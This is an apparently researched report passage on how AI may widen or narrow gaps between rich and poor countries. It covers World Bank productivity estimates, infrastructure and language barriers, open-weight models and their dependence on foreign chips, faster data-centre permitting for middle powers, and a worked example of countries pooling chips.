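According to the World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), generative AI puts 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation, compared with 14.2% in high-income countries. It could make workers meaningfully more productive in 16.2% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries and 18.7% in high-income countries. For every job at risk, it could therefore make workers more productive in about 3.6 jobs in low- and middle-income countries,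 but only 1.3 in high-income countries.

These figures are more encouraging about absolute gains than about the gap between countries. The World Bank expects productivity to rise much less in developing economies than in rich ones if AI use stays as uneven as it is now. The figures also show only which jobs AI could affect, not how those jobs have changed.

Evidence from individual projects is still thin. The World Bank found that only 0.2% of articles about AI in health care measured its effect on patients' health or the quality or efficiency of care. It also says that definitive evidence of faster economic growth or better public services at scale is hard to find. The results from Telangana are the largest changes rather than averages.

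Most of the benefits so far come from AI that makes predictions, such as weather forecasts, rather than from agents that carry out long tasks. Once the model is built, a forecast needs little compute and can serve a million farmers, whereas a million agents doing different jobs need far more chips. Small AI can therefore improve life in a poor country without giving it anything like the workforce of agents that a rich country could run.

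#### Electricity, language and schools

Even small AI needs basic infrastructure. Nearly a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa lack reliable electricity, and more than two thirds lack dependable internet access. Almost 90% of the region's 10-year-olds can't read a simple text. People who can't read can use AI through voice calls, but only if it understands their language.

Imported tools can also give bad advice. An AI tool used in Nigeria recommended far too many laboratory tests because it was trained on medical data from rich countries. A clinic that followed its advice would have wasted money it needed for treatment. Adapting such a tool requires local data and people who can work with that data, and poor countries are often short of both.

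AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies. The World Bank estimates that steam engines took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries and the internet about 20, whereas middle-income countries produced half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. But low-income countries, which have about 8% of the world's people, account for less than 1% of ChatGPT use, and 2.2 billion people worldwide are still offline, according to the World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026).

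More than 80 countries had published a national AI strategy by mid-2026, but only one of the 25 low-income countries, Rwanda, had done so. A strategy is a weak measure of preparation, since a country can publish one without connecting its schools to the internet. Still, the divide may be widest between middle-income countries that can adapt AI and poor countries that can't yet use it reliably.

#### The UN panel's warning

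On 1 July 2026, the United Nations released the *Preliminary Report* of its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The report warns that AI may worsen global inequality because adoption and investment are spreading unevenly, according to The News International's *UN issues stark warning as rapid AI growth may worsen global inequality* (2026). Maria Ressa, who co-chairs the panel, said the forces driving AI forward "are not the forces that will deliver its benefits", according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

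The panel also warns that by the time governments have clear evidence about AI, it may be too late to act on it. This applies to inequality between countries because national income statistics can take years to show that a country is falling behind. By then, its companies may depend on a foreign supplier and its best engineers may have left. But acting early has costs too, since a poor government that buys the wrong technology has less money for electricity and schools, which would be useful whatever happens with AI.

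### Chinese open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on suitable hardware. The developer can't take back a downloaded copy or raise its price, so open-weight models protect countries from some kinds of cut-off. They also limit what other companies can charge. In the insurer example, a foreign company could not demand $90 million for its agents if the insurer could run an open model for $30 million.

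Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. The World Bank lists Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and France's Mistral among the models that developers can adapt to local languages and laws. Singapore's national AI programme has built a version of SEA-LION, its model for Southeast Asian languages, on Qwen. This saved the programme the high cost of training a comparable model from scratch.

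Chinese AI models often run on American hardware. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that the infrastructure behind America's lead in chips and cloud services also helps Chinese models spread. A country can therefore depend on China for its models and on the United States for the chips to run them. This is safer than depending on one country for both, because a model already on a server keeps working if China stops releasing new ones, and the same chips can run a different model.

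A country that downloads a model still depends on others. It needs chips to run the model, and its copy will fall behind unless someone keeps releasing better ones. Chinese models also tend to follow the Chinese government's line on subjects such as Taiwan, so a country that builds its schools' software on one may import that bias. Developers can retrain a model to reduce the bias once they have found it.

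The supply of open models could also shrink. The World Bank reports that open models have made up a steadily smaller share of notable new models since 2020. Companies release models for free partly to win users, and may stop once they have enough. Governments worried about terrorism might also restrict open models, which would leave poorer countries more dependent.

### Options for middle powers

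Countries such as Germany, South Korea and Australia are rich enough to buy many chips, but they have few so far. In 2025, the European Union had less than 5% of the world's high-performance AI compute. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say the main obstacle is how long it takes to get a data centre running, not the price of electricity. They estimate that this takes about 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany.

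In one paper's financial model, a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre about $550 million, more than it would lose if electricity prices doubled. Governments could therefore attract investment by speeding up permits and grid connections, without paying large subsidies. The paper acknowledges that the model depends on many debatable assumptions, but the European Union's experience supports its conclusion. The EU received 76 expressions of interest in its "AI gigafactories" in June 2025, and a year later no one had started building.

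Phillips-Robins and colleagues also want democracies to form a coalition that shares energy, money and supply chains. They compare hosting data centres to producing oil, and suggest that even a group with less than 10% of global compute could hurt others by threatening to shut that compute down. But members of OPEC, the oil producers' group, mostly own their oil, while American companies own many of the data centres in other countries, which weakens the comparison. If a host government shut one down, the owner could move the work elsewhere and refuse to build there again.

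A coalition led by the United States would also do little to protect its members from the United States, since one of its aims is to tie them more closely to American technology. Some members have leverage. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of those chips. But the Netherlands does not decide alone how to use its leverage. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has blocked ASML from selling its best machines to China since 2019.

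#### Sharing a pool of chips

Smaller countries could share compute without waiting for a large coalition. Suppose five countries each need 1,000 chips to run public services all year, but 5,000 during the two months when they train a model for their own language. If each country bought its own chips, they would need 25,000 in total. If they shared chips and took turns training, they would need only 9,000, with 5,000 for the country training and 1,000 for each of the others. At $40,000 per chip, sharing would cut the cost from $1 billion to $360 million.

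Such a pool would have less than 0.2% of the compute Google owned at the end of 2025, so it could not compete with the largest companies. But it could run open-weight models to keep hospitals and tax offices working if a foreign supplier cut them off. The five countries would still have to buy the chips from abroad and replace them every few years.

They would also have to trust each other, because the country hosting the chips could keep them for itself in a crisis. They could reduce this risk by putting 1,800 chips in each country and connecting the sites. Training across several sites is slower, but no member could then take more than a fifth of the chips, and each would have enough at home to run its own public services.
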